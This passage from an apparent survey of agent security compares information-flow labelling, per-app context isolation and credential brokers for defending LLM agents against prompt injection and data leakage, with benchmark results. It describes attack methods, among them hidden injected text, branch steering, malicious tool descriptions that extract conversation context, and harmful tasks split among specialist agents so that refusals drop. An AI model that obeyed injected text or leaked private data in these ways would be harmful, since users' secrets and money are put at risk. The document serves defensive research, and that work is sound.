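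The rule can also catch mistakes that no attacker caused. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an assistant answers Alex's unread emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not yet allowed to see the figures, has written to ask about them. After the assistant has read both emails, the permitted readers of its reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it cannot send the reply to Marco without approval.

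### What the guarantee covers

Costa and colleagues show that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Suppose an agent carries out exactly the same actions on two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets. Explicit secrecy requires everything public to be the same after both runs, so an outsider sees no difference.

The property does not cover what an outsider can learn from the choice of actions, such as the midwifery sites that the booking assistant opens. Researchers have since tested how much these browsing choices reveal when Fides is in use. The model also leaves out the timing of actions and the size of network packets. A stronger property, non-interference, would cover the choice of actions, but Costa and colleagues considered it too restrictive because an agent that had read anything private could then use hardly any tool with public effects.

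The guarantee also requires that the user, the planning model, the system's instructions and the tools be trustworthy, and that the labels and policies be correct. A user who pastes hostile text into her request defeats the system, because it treats everything she types as trusted.

Correct labels take work. In May 2026 Microsoft released Fides as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the software treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. A developer who forgot to label the email tool would therefore let hostile text into the context without warning, and the software would treat an unlabelled health record as public.

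Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, proposes labelling each tool instead of each piece of data, which requires fewer labels. But no single label fits a tool that reads both public and private files, so the developer must split it in two or make it report each file's label. Ntousakis tried the design on one known attack and did not run a benchmark.

### Security, completed tasks and cost

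Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and Slack. It has 97 user tasks and plants injections in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o. The table shows how many injections succeeded and what share of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
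|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides, checks turned off | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| Fides | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against Fides. The researchers inspected them by hand and concluded that the scoring was wrong or that the policy permitted the action. With the checks turned off, hiding text in variables stopped most but not all attacks, because the planner could still open a variable and read the injection.

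Fides completed far fewer tasks than the ordinary agent, averaging 50% against 84% across the four environments. Some of the gap arose because GPT-4o confused variable names and made unnecessary tool calls. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, Fides rose from 41% to 68% on the travel tasks. Newer models may close more of the gap, but they cannot complete tasks that the policy forbids.

CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured its token use on AgentDojo with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For the median task, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

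In November 2026, *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) reported a larger independent test of CaMeL, on 15 open-weight models with between 1.7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Of 13,935 attacks, 20 succeeded, compared with 2,322 against undefended agents. However, when there was no attack, CaMeL completed 24.9% of tasks, while the undefended agents completed 59.4%. It also used about 94,000 tokens per run, more than three times as many as the undefended agents. Small models often failed to write a program that would run, and one model failed in 68% of runs. These results are weak evidence of how CaMeL performs with the large models it was designed for.

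When a model writes a broken program for CaMeL, the user's task fails but her data stays protected. Xu and colleagues also tested three defences in which the agent's own model writes a policy, a plan or a list of constraints that code then enforces. Mistakes in these rules or plans could permit an attack, and each defence let attacks through on at least 11 of the 15 models.

Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, bases permissions on the user's words. Before reading any tool result, the model must list every action that would change something. Code then allows an action only if the user's request states each recipient, amount and destination, or if the user confirms the action. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded. CapLite completed 29.0% of tasks under attack, compared with 27.2% for CaMeL, and used less than a fifth as many tokens.

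CapLite controls who receives a message but not what the message contains. If the user names her physiotherapist as the recipient, CapLite does not stop the assistant from including the user's mental health history. Fides could stop this, but someone would have to write a label for that history that excludes the physiotherapist.

### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

Some requests contain little information the planner can use. If the user says, "Do whatever the clinic's email asks," the agent cannot know the steps until it has read the email. Costa and colleagues classified 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, 42.9% of its Slack tasks and 43.8% of its banking tasks as dependent on data in this way. One banking task requires the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker wants it to do.

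Fides offers two ways to handle such tasks. The planner can open the variable and read the email, but this makes its context untrusted, so the policy then blocks most consequential actions. The planner can instead query the quarantined model for a restricted answer, such as a yes or no on whether the email requests an appointment. A yes or no carries at most one bit, which is too little to hold an injected command, so a policy may allow the planner to act on it. The attacker can still choose the answer and cause the assistant to book an appointment nobody wanted. Costa and colleagues did not include restricted answers in their AgentDojo experiments.

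Agents that operate a computer through its screen depend on what they see at almost every step. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to these agents by having the planner plan for many possible screens in advance. The interpreter then follows the branch of the plan that matches a quarantined vision model's description of the screen. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

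An attacker cannot add a branch to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. For example, an advertisement can imitate a cookie notice. The plan already has a branch for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They left out CaMeL's policies, which suit tools with a clear meaning, such as `send_email`, whereas a click may close a window or delete a file, depending on where it lands.

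In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) found that branch steering succeeded in 87.8% of cases against the adapted CaMeL and 90.5% against an ordinary agent, so fixing the plan in advance hardly helped. Their own system, COBRA, also fixes in advance which destinations and values each branch may use. No attacks succeeded against COBRA, and its benign utility was 97%.

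False content remains a problem even when the agent takes the right branch. An email can cause the quarantined model to return an empty or misleading summary, and the planner will pass it on. Costa and colleagues reply that a policy can require trusted arguments as well as a trusted decision. Such a policy would stop the agent from forwarding any summary of the email, whether false or accurate.

### Spreading labels and careless approvals

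Labels only become more restrictive as an agent works. Once the text of an untrusted email enters the context, the rest of the session is untrusted unless the software removes the text. Microsoft lists this as a current limitation of Fides in Agent Framework. Some designs slow the spread of restrictive labels by giving each app its own context, and a system called GAAP keeps private data outside the model. Otherwise, when an action is blocked, the software usually asks the user.

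Users don't read these questions carefully. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that people approve roughly 93% of the permission requests from its programming agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. CaMeL's designers acknowledge the same danger and add that someone has to write and maintain the security policies.

Kolluri and colleagues, who work on Fides, reply that its critics use the wrong baseline. Many commercial agents already ask for approval before every consequential action, while an agent with labels needs to ask only when a check fails. They therefore propose counting the approvals an agent needs for the tasks it completes. On AgentDojo, basic label tracking reduced this count by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

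Their improved agent, Prudentia, tells the planner about the labels and policies so it can avoid unnecessary violations. It can also ask the user to endorse text, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. If a colleague emails a list of ten jobs, endorsing the list once can replace ten separate approvals. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than earlier designs.

However, endorsement makes each answer matter more. A user who endorses an email without noticing the white text at the bottom has approved everything that text can make the agent do. The study counted approvals without attacks and assumed that users would grant them, so it does not show how often people would endorse a hostile email. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer a similar shortcut for private data. They argue that the user should approve each disclosure separately because whether it is appropriate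 depends on the situation.

Kim and colleagues extended labels to the command line, where a single command can start other programs and nobody can reliably predict its effects. Their system, Flowsh, runs the command in a closed environment and records which files and websites it reads. It holds back file changes until it has checked the labels, and it checks network requests before they leave because data can't be recalled once sent.

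The researchers compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee safety. Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office work and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. However, its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower on office work and 9.7 points lower on Terminal-Bench. When the researchers allowed no approvals, none of the attacks on Flowsh succeeded.

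### Deciding whether a message reveals a secret

Labels can also block messages that reveal nothing. After the assistant has read the health record, even "See you on Tuesday" inherits the record's restrictions. To let such messages through, the system has to check whether the text contains protected information. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, use a separate language model for this check.

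The attackers in Shim and colleagues' study ask the agent for help with what looks like ordinary shared work, without injecting commands. In one scenario, an attacker creates a page mixing true and false statements about a man's health, and asks an agent with access to his records to delete the errors. The agent writes nothing private, but the attacker can tell that the statements left on the page are true. Three attacks of this type extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% of the protected items from an agent whose prompt contained detailed rules about consent.

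Their defence, FlowSeal, has three levels of confidentiality: external destinations at the bottom (⊥), the agent's working memory in the middle, and protected records at the top (⊤). The agent may write content *c* to destination *d* only if:

ℓ(*c*) ⊑ ℓ(*d*) or declassify(*c*, *d*) = SAFE

The symbol ⊑ means "is no more restricted than". The function *declassify* is the separate model, which sees the protected records and the proposed message but not the attacker's conversation. Ordinary code calls it whenever the agent tries to write to an unknown recipient, so an attacker cannot persuade the agent to skip the check. Shim and colleagues prove that no protected content reaches an unauthorised destination unless *declassify* makes a mistake. The theorem therefore depends on a language model's judgement, although that model is harder to manipulate than one that talks to the attacker.

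Across eight attacks, FlowSeal leaked 0% to 3.3% of the protected items and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. When the researchers replaced the separate model with a rule that blocked every message to an unknown recipient, the agent completed no harmless tasks. When they let every such message through, leakage in one attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9%.

FlowSeal also did poorly in another test, where the data's owner would consent if asked and disclosure was therefore the correct outcome. It delivered 32.7% of the requested items, while four prompt-based defences delivered between 61.0% and 85.6%. FlowSeal delivered fewer mainly because its agent asked for consent less often.

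Shim and colleagues argue that their attacks would also work against Fides because its language model enforces the policies. They did not test Fides, and their claim conflicts with the design that Costa and colleagues describe, in which a policy engine outside the model checks the labels. With correct reader labels and a strict policy, Fides should refuse to write anything derived from the man's health record to a page that the attacker can read. It would also refuse harmless messages from the same context.

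## Giving each app or tool its own context

Label tracking lets private data and untrusted text into the same agent and then restricts what the agent may do. Another approach gives each app its own model and context, so one app's data reaches another only if a component outside both passes it on.

### What apps can do to each other in a shared context

Suppose the user in the booking example has connected her assistant to a clinic app, a travel app and a review app. If all three share one context, the model can copy a detail from the clinic app into a request to the travel app. Text from the review app can also change how the model uses the other two.

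Data can leak between apps even without an attacker. In *ISOLATEGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) gave an assistant a health app and a travel app. The user booked a doctor's appointment, mentioning recent heart surgery, hypertension and asthma, and later asked for a flight to Paris. The travel app's description requested any personal information already on record, so the assistant included the medical history in the flight booking.

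A hostile app can deliberately use the shared context to change what another app does. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) studied the apps that developers offer inside ChatGPT. The catalogue grew from 122 apps in December 2025 to 888 in May 2026, and all the apps in a conversation share its context. The researchers built a sightseeing app and a hotel app for their own accounts. When the user asked about Tokyo, the sightseeing app returned a normal list of sights but also added text that changed the destination to Osaka. When the user later asked for a hotel, ChatGPT used the benign hotel app to search in Osaka. The attack worked on all six models tested, including GPT-5.5 Thinking, although the paper does not report how often. The user would probably blame the hotel app, because the error appeared there.

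Wang and colleagues reported the problem to OpenAI in March 2026. OpenAI ruled it out of scope for its bug bounty programme, which treated prompt injection as model behaviour rather than a platform vulnerability.

Many other assistants connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. MCP specifies how an assistant communicates with each tool server, but it does not specify the boundaries inside the assistant (*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, 2026). According to *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), even a server that validates every tool individually can allow unsafe behaviour when tools exchange files or parameters.

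Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, tested assistants connected to one compromised server, using older models such as GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when it was the only server and 78.3% when there were four others. They also measured how stricter boundaries between servers affected security and usefulness:

| Data flow between servers | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
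|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted (the MCP default) | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user approves | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Forbidding all data exchange between servers prevents many ordinary tasks, such as reading a setting from a file and using it to query a database. Telling the model not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation only reduced the attack success rate from 61.3% to 47.2%.

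### IsolateGPT's hub and spokes

IsolateGPT lets apps exchange information with the user's approval. Each app runs in a separate process, called a spoke, with its own model instance and memory. A central hub receives the user's requests and stores the conversation history. The hub has a planning model, but ordinary code controls the messages between the hub and the spokes, so a prompt injection cannot take over that channel.

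If the user asks the assistant to email a file from her cloud drive, the steps are:

1. The hub's planner selects the email app and notes that it will need the cloud drive.
2. With the user's permission, the hub sends the email spoke her request and any stored data the app needs.
3. The email spoke's model makes its own plan and requests a file-retrieval function from the hub. It cannot contact the cloud drive app directly or see which apps the user has installed.
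4. The hub supplies a fixed format for the request and the reply. Code discards any message that does not fit.
5. The user approves the request, the cloud drive spoke finds the file, and the user approves the reply.
6. The user gives final approval before the app sends the email.

The hub compares each request with the plan it made before any app had read outside content. If a hostile email makes the email app request other documents, the request does not match the plan, and the permission dialog includes a warning.

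A format check can confirm that a value is a date or a web address, but it cannot detect instructions hidden in free text. Wu and colleagues knew of no reliable automatic test for these, so they relied on the user to read free-text messages.

The IsolateGPT paper compares its system with an otherwise similar assistant whose apps share one context, with both running on GPT-4. Of 1,598 attacks, 20.2% succeeded against the shared-context assistant. Against IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, always with a warning. Stopping those attacks depends on users refusing permission, but users often approve such requests without reading them carefully, and the study did not test how people would respond.

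Isolation did not reduce accuracy on a set of standard tasks. Both assistants scored 100% on tasks with one app or several independent apps, and 95% on tasks where apps had to exchange data. IsolateGPT was slower, however, especially with several apps:

| Type of task | Shared context | IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No app | 19.5 s | 21.4 s |
| One app | 32.0 s | 39.2 s |
| Several independent apps | 30.3 s | 65.3 s |
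| Several apps exchanging data | 24.7 s | 49.3 s |

The extra time was under 30% for about three-quarters of the queries, and a sample of queries cost 1.85 times as much to run. These times leave out how long users take to grant permissions, because the test granted them all automatically. They are also based on every spoke starting from nothing, which would be less common in regular use. The absolute times are out of date because this early test used a slow model, but the design still needs the extra planning steps.

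In the flight example, IsolateGPT's hub also proposed sending the user's medical history to the travel app. When the user refused, the app didn't get the name and email address it needed either. A minimiser like AirGapAgent's could have withheld the medical history and sent the name and email address.

IsolateGPT is also not designed to stop an attack within a single app, only to make it harder for the attack to spread to others. If the clinic app holds the user's record and reads a hostile message, the message can still manipulate that app's model.

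### A design for ChatGPT apps

Wang and colleagues propose a similar separation for ChatGPT, which they describe as an ideal model and did not build. It has four parts:

- **Global context.** This is the conversation the user sees. It belongs to the user and the platform, and apps cannot write to it directly.
- **Per-app contexts.** Each time the assistant calls an app, the platform creates a new context for it. The main model fills this with a summary of the relevant part of the conversation.
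- **Contained app prompts.** Any text an app sends to the model stays in that app's context.
- **Return-path mediation.** A mediator checks what the app returns before it enters the global context.

The sightseeing app's text about Osaka would then stay in its own context unless the app included it in the list of sights it returned. The mediator would have to catch it there, but the mediator is also a language model reading free text, so the text could manipulate it too. Wang and colleagues conclude that isolation can reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

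Their conclusion holds when the main model has to read what the app returns. Fides avoids this in some tasks by storing the result as a variable that the planner never reads. That would work if the user only wanted to see a list of hotels, but would be harder if she wanted the assistant to choose one.

### Missing isolation in current agents

An operating system gives each program its own memory, so one program cannot read another's data without an explicit channel. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) looked for similar boundaries in four popular open-source agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found none. Each agent's tools left their results in one shared context, where the output of one tool could influence the next.

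The researchers ran 16 attacks on each agent, mainly with an open-weight Qwen model, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. In one test, a user gave the agent a secret and a second user asked for it, and all four agents disclosed it. In another, one skill (an add-on that teaches the agent a task) read a secret that a different skill had saved. This attack worked on OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, but did not apply to IronClaw.

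A stronger model helped in some cases. With GPT-5.5, IronClaw returned only a redacted version of the other user's secret, but OpenClaw still disclosed it.

Pirch and colleagues recommend giving each tool call a context that contains only the data it needs, with explicit input and output channels. They also suggest separate session records and working files for each user. Separate files matter because the second skill found the secret in a file, which separating the models' contexts would not have prevented.

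IronClaw runs some tools in a sandbox, which limits their access to files and the network. NemoClaw runs the whole agent in one. These sandboxes blocked several attacks on the host computer but did not stop one user from getting another user's data through the agent.

### When the agent hands its context to a tool

A tool's code usually cannot read the conversation. It receives only its arguments, the values the agent fills in when it calls the tool, such as a date or a search term. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextLeak*, showed that a malicious tool can obtain the conversation through these arguments. Once a user has installed the tool, the theft requires three things:

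1. The agent selects the tool.
2. The agent includes private context in the arguments.
3. The tool's code sends the arguments to the attacker.

An attacker can use the tool's name and description to bring about the first two, because the agent reads them when it decides which tool to call and what to send. Jia and colleagues trained a model to write such descriptions and tested them on agents that were not used in training. With GPT-5.1, the agent selected the malicious tool in 71% of tests targeting the user's request and 67% of those targeting the conversation history. When it did, the arguments it sent closely matched the private text, scoring 0.95 and 0.91 on a scale where 1 is an exact copy. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, selected the tool in 22 of 100 tests.

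Four detectors missed between 97% and 100% of the malicious descriptions, which looked like ordinary documentation. The agent could check the arguments of each tool call for private data before making it, but legitimate tools often need such data, so a strict check would block them too.

A sandbox that stops the tool from opening the user's files would not prevent this theft, because the agent supplies the data. Jia and colleagues did not test separate contexts, but their three conditions suggest that keeping the private data from the model that fills in the arguments would work. In IsolateGPT, the malicious tool's spoke would not hold the user's conversations with other apps. If the description led the spoke's model to request them, the user would see a permission dialog.

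The protection would be incomplete because the spoke still receives the user's request, which may mention the pregnancy. The hub's planner also reads every app's description and depends on somebody having vetted it, which is a weak assumption given how many the detectors missed. Label checks could also block private arguments if the tool's owner is not a permitted reader.

### When a component sees only part of a task

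Separation can also make a harmful request harder to recognise. An email app that receives a file and an address may have no evidence that the address came from an attacker. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues measured a related effect in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (April 2026). They gave harmful requests to single agents and to teams in which a coordinator divided the work among specialists. In the browser tests, for example, one specialist could only open pages and another could only fill in forms.

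The table shows the results for GPT-4o on 100 harmful and 42 harmless browser tasks.

| Arrangement | Harmful tasks completed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 92.9% |
| Coordinator and one general agent | 5% | 83.3% |
| Coordinator and two specialists | 38% | 95.2% |
| Coordinator and three specialists | 27% | 97.6% |
| Coordinator and four specialists | 31% | 97.6% |
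| Four specialists who all see the goal, no coordinator | 7% | 81.0% |

The teams of specialists were better at harmless tasks, so an ordinary performance test would not reveal the problem. The effect also depended on the task. In coding, even a coordinator with one general agent completed more harmful tasks than a single agent (14.4% against 9.4%), and a chain in which each specialist passed its work to the next completed the most (42.5%).

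Newer or better-trained models completed few of the harmful browser tasks. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% in any arrangement, and Claude Sonnet 4 at most 7%. Qwen3-VL's completion rate rose from 9% as a single agent to 40% with two specialist agents.

Hagag and colleagues attribute the increase to fragmentation, in which each specialist sees too little to recognise the harm. This is probably only part of the explanation, because refusals at the planning stage fell from 75% to between 40% and 45% even though the coordinator had the whole request. Harmful completions also went from 31% to 33% when four specialists could see the team's full history of actions and reasoning. Across the three types of task, shared memory did not reliably improve safety.

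The user was the attacker in these tests, whereas context isolation is meant to protect an honest user from hostile apps and text. The study did not test prompt injection, so it does not show that IsolateGPT's spokes would be easier to deceive. Still, its results are a reason to have a trusted component check the whole task, as IsolateGPT's hub does when it compares requests with its plan.

### Subagents that only save space

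Many agents already divide their work among several contexts for a different reason. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that tool results can fill the context window during a long task and make the model lose track of its goal. Developers therefore have agents summarise old material. They may also use subagents, which are extra model instances that each do part of the work in a new context and return a short answer.

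For example, the booking assistant might have a subagent read 20 clinic websites and return the three best options. This keeps the websites' text out of the main context, but the subagent may have the same files, credentials and tools as the main agent. A hostile page could then make the subagent send out the health record directly. To isolate the websites for security, the developer would have to withhold the record and the payment key from the subagent, limit where it can send data, and treat its answer as untrusted.

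Summaries have a similar weakness. Pirch and colleagues note that summarising may separate tools' data by accident, but none of the four agents had a policy of separating it. Summarising can also save injected text to the agent's long-term memory, where it may affect later tasks.

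## Keeping private data and credentials outside the model

An agent can use some data without the model reading it. The payment company needs the user's payment key to take the physiotherapist's deposit, but the model only has to decide that the deposit is due. A developer can give the model a name for the key and leave the key itself with ordinary software, often called a credential broker. The broker adds the key after the model has written the request.

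An API key that enters the context tends to spread. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, describe how a key pasted into a chat can end up in the conversation history, logs, saved memory, generated code and error messages. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied leaks in add-on skills for agents and found that an attacker could immediately use 89.6% of the leaked credentials. Debug logging, in which a program prints data for the programmer to check, accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities. Agent programs feed this output back to the model, so any key in it enters the context.

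### The payment key from storage to use

Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, part of the documentation for the company's hosted agents, describes one way to build a broker. In the booking example, it would work like this:

1. The developer's software stores the user's payment key in a vault under the name PAYMENT_KEY, with a list of the websites that may receive it. The list contains only the payment company's address. From then on, the vault accepts a replacement key but never returns the stored one.
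2. When the session starts, the sandbox where the agent's code runs receives a meaningless placeholder under that name.
3. The model writes a request to charge the deposit, with the placeholder where the key belongs.
4. As the request leaves the sandbox, the broker checks its destination. If the address is on the list, the broker replaces the placeholder with the real key.
5. The payment company charges the card and returns a receipt, which the model can read.

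If the white paragraph in the patient review persuades the model to send the key to another website, that website receives only the placeholder.

The developer can also restrict the substitution to a request's headers, where most services expect a key. Substituting in the body is riskier because the body often contains text the agent has been working with. For example, if an approved service publishes comments, a hijacked agent could post the placeholder as a comment. The broker would replace it with the real key, and the service would publish the key.

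The substitution works only on outgoing requests. If a service replies with a new access token, the token reaches the sandbox in readable form, so Anthropic advises developers to obtain such tokens themselves and store them in the vault. The method also fails with programs that use the key to compute a signature, because they would sign with the placeholder.

### Brokers in current products

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar broker that runs on the user's own computer. It normally takes the real key from the operating system's password store, and the sandbox receives a placeholder such as "proxy-managed". If a third-party add-on needs a credential, the user approves the domains that may receive it. For SSH keys, which prove identity by signing messages, code in the sandbox can request a signature but cannot copy the key. Some settings weaken this separation, including one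 that sends real sign-in tokens into the sandbox.

The user also needs a way to supply a secret without typing it into the chat. In OpenClaw, the agent can ask for a secret by name and give a reason. The user then types it into a masked prompt, and the software writes it directly to the store.

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a broker outside the agent's environment. It warns that a secrets manager alone is not enough, because any code the agent writes can still access a secret copied from the manager into the environment. The key that connects the environment to OpenAI's service has to remain readable there, but it permits nothing else. In Codex cloud, OpenAI's hosted programming agent, secrets are instead available while a setup script installs software, and the system removes them before the agent starts. This suits a password for downloading a software package, but not a payment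 key that the agent needs at the end of its task.

Few outsiders have published tests of these brokers. Kenney and colleagues tested their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault, in September 2026. Code in the sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub, although the researchers found no key in its environment variables, its request headers or the files they checked. Three websites that return whatever they receive also showed no key. All 16 security checks passed, but a connection to another service failed because the broker put the key in a header and the service expected it in the URL. Sixteen checks by the vendor are weak evidence, and they did not cover redirects or a compromised destination.

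Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents*, an outside examination of Anthropic's system, reports that vault secrets never entered the sandbox and that changing the sandbox's settings did not let code bypass the outgoing proxy. But the default configuration enabled every tool and left network access unrestricted.

### GAAP: references to personal data

A model never has to reason about the characters in a payment key, or about the content of many personal details, such as a date of birth that the assistant copies into a form. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, which first appeared in April 2026, also uses references for such details. Its system, GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), comes from researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Google. GAAP usually runs on the user's own computer, between the model and its tools.

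The user refers to private data by name, as in "give the clinic my date of birth". A database holds the names and values. The model receives the names and writes a plan, which is a numbered list of tool calls and if-statements. GAAP runs the plan and looks up the values itself. If an item the plan needs is missing, GAAP asks the user for it. An optional search tool can suggest a value from the user's files, which the user must confirm.

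GAAP labels each value with its name, and anything the plan derives from the value inherits the label. A second database holds the user's permissions. Each row names a data item and an outside party, such as a company or an email address, and records whether that party may receive the item. For a tool call *c*, let *D*(*c*) be the set of private items that affect it and *P*(*c*) the set of parties that would receive them. The rule is:

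*c* may run only if the user allows *p* to receive *d*, for every *d* in *D*(*c*) and every *p* in *P*(*c*)

If the database has no answer for a pair, GAAP pauses and prompts the user. It saves the answer for later tasks unless the user allows the disclosure "just once", and the user can revoke a saved permission at any time.

GAAP uses short descriptions of each tool, called annotations, to work out who would receive the data. These make its questions much more specific. For example, it can ask whether to share one file with one address, whereas without annotations it might ask whether to share every file with everyone the email tool can reach.

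### Tracking disclosures over time

Data the user shares with one party can come back in that party's reply and then reach someone else. Suppose the assistant tells the clinic about the pregnancy on Monday. On Thursday, the user asks it to forward the clinic's confirmation to her manager, forgetting that it mentions prenatal treatment.

GAAP keeps a disclosure log of which items it has sent to whom. The log shows that the clinic knows about the pregnancy, so GAAP labels the confirmation accordingly and requests permission to share that information with the manager. An annotation that lists what a service never returns can prevent unnecessary warnings. For example, a food-ordering service might repeat the order but not the password.

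Sometimes the model has to read private data to decide what to do next. GAAP treats the company that runs the model as another outside party, so showing the model this data also requires the user's permission. The model then writes a new plan, and every tool call in that plan inherits the labels of the data the model has read. CaMeL does not allow this second plan.

### Why the model and prompt need not be trusted

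GAAP's threat model assumes an attacker who can read everything that goes into the model, dictate everything it writes and control some or all of the services the agent uses. GAAP guarantees that this attacker learns no private data except what the user has agreed to share with the model's provider or those services. The guarantee covers hostile web pages, a dishonest provider and ordinary mistakes by the model.

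The attacker can write any plan, but GAAP's own code still has to run it. Suppose a plan looks up the user's social security number and puts it in a field for her phone number. GAAP labels the number based on its database entry, not on the plan's description of it, so it checks the permission for the social security number.

Unlike Fides, GAAP also covers some cases where the choice of action reveals private data. A hostile plan might call one tool if the user has diabetes and another if she does not. Neither call contains medical data, but anyone who sees which tool ran learns whether she has diabetes. GAAP labels the calls in both branches with the diabetes entry and checks permission before either one runs.

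The user still has to trust GAAP's code and the annotations, and answer GAAP's questions sensibly. GAAP does not protect anything she types directly into her request, and it does not hide when she makes requests. An internet provider that watches the agent's traffic is outside the threat model. GAAP also isn't designed for programming agents, whose improvised scripts are harder to analyse than calls to known tools.

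More generally, GAAP protects confidentiality but not the correctness of the agent's actions. An injection could still make the assistant cancel an appointment, as long as this disclosed nothing without permission. In one test without an attack, a model picked the wrong email about a password reset, and the plan then used the unsafe sender's address.

### GAAP's results and costs

The researchers ran GAAP with GPT-5.6-Sol on 20 tasks and tried seven kinds of attack, none of which succeeded. All seven worked on at least some tasks against an ordinary agent. Five worked against a defence in which a model judged every tool call, and five worked against Conseca, in which an isolated model writes rules for the agent. GAAP's design should block all seven, so the test mainly checks that the code works as intended.

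GAAP completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than the ordinary agent. It did about as well as the ordinary agent on AgentDojo and 10% worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more unexpected steps. For both benchmarks, the researchers assumed the user would approve every disclosure.

Across the two benchmarks, the protection increased the average task time from 28 to 188 seconds (6.7 times as long) and the total cost from $28.25 to $80.78 (2.9 times as much). The cost rose largely because the model wrote plan branches that never ran.

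GAAP asked the user an average of 1.5 questions per task, compared with 3.8 when it could not save permissions. Of the 100 tasks tested, 80 were variations on the other 20, so saved permissions may have applied more often than they would for a user with more varied tasks. Conseca asked only 0.2 questions per task because its agent often decided for itself that a disclosure was safe.

GAAP stores the user's approvals, so a careless one does more harm. If she mistakenly lets a review site learn that she is pregnant, later tasks can disclose it to that site again without a new approval.

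### Limiting what a hidden credential can do

An attacker who controls the agent can spend the user's money without reading her payment key. Suppose an injection makes the booking assistant order a $500 gift card through the same payment company. The broker adds the key because the destination is approved. GAAP could also allow the payment if the user had already let the company receive the key, because its permissions specify a data item and a recipient but not an amount. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program misuses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

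Kenney and colleagues scored several threats on a scale of up to 25, before and after adding their broker. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but that for a credential with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the vendor's own judgements, not measurements. The difference is still plausible, since hiding a credential does not reduce its permissions.

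The credential itself can be restricted. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a payment token that works for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry time. The seller never receives the card number, and the agent can revoke the token. For a $60 deposit, the booking assistant could issue a token that only the clinic can use, for at most $60, within the next hour. If a hostile page obtained the token, an attacker could not use it to pay another seller.

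However, in Stripe's design the agent chooses these limits. If the model makes that choice, an injection could lead it to name the wrong seller or a higher amount, so someone else needs to check. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes such a check in Link, Stripe's digital wallet. The agent submits a spend request and receives a one-time card or a limited token only after the user approves the request on the web or in an app. The agent also writes the explanation that the user reads, and a deceived agent may explain a fraudulent payment convincingly, so the user should check the seller and the amount herself. Stripe plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent can pay without asking.

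When several agents share a task, each one should hold only the permissions it needs. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) presents a broker that issues a new short-lived token, limited to the work being delegated, whenever one agent passes work to another. The token is valid only for the agent that receives it, so a thief who copies it cannot use it under another identity. Revoking a token also cancels any tokens derived from it. Under this scheme, a subagent that reads clinic reviews would have no permission to make payments. In Anthropic's hosted system, by contrast, the credentials in a vault apply to every agent in a session, so a developer would have to run the review reader in a separate session without the payment vault.

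### Controlling outgoing connections

A broker protects the payment key but not a health record that the model has already read. Another safeguard is an allowlist of domains that the developer or user has approved. Software outside the model blocks connections to every other domain.

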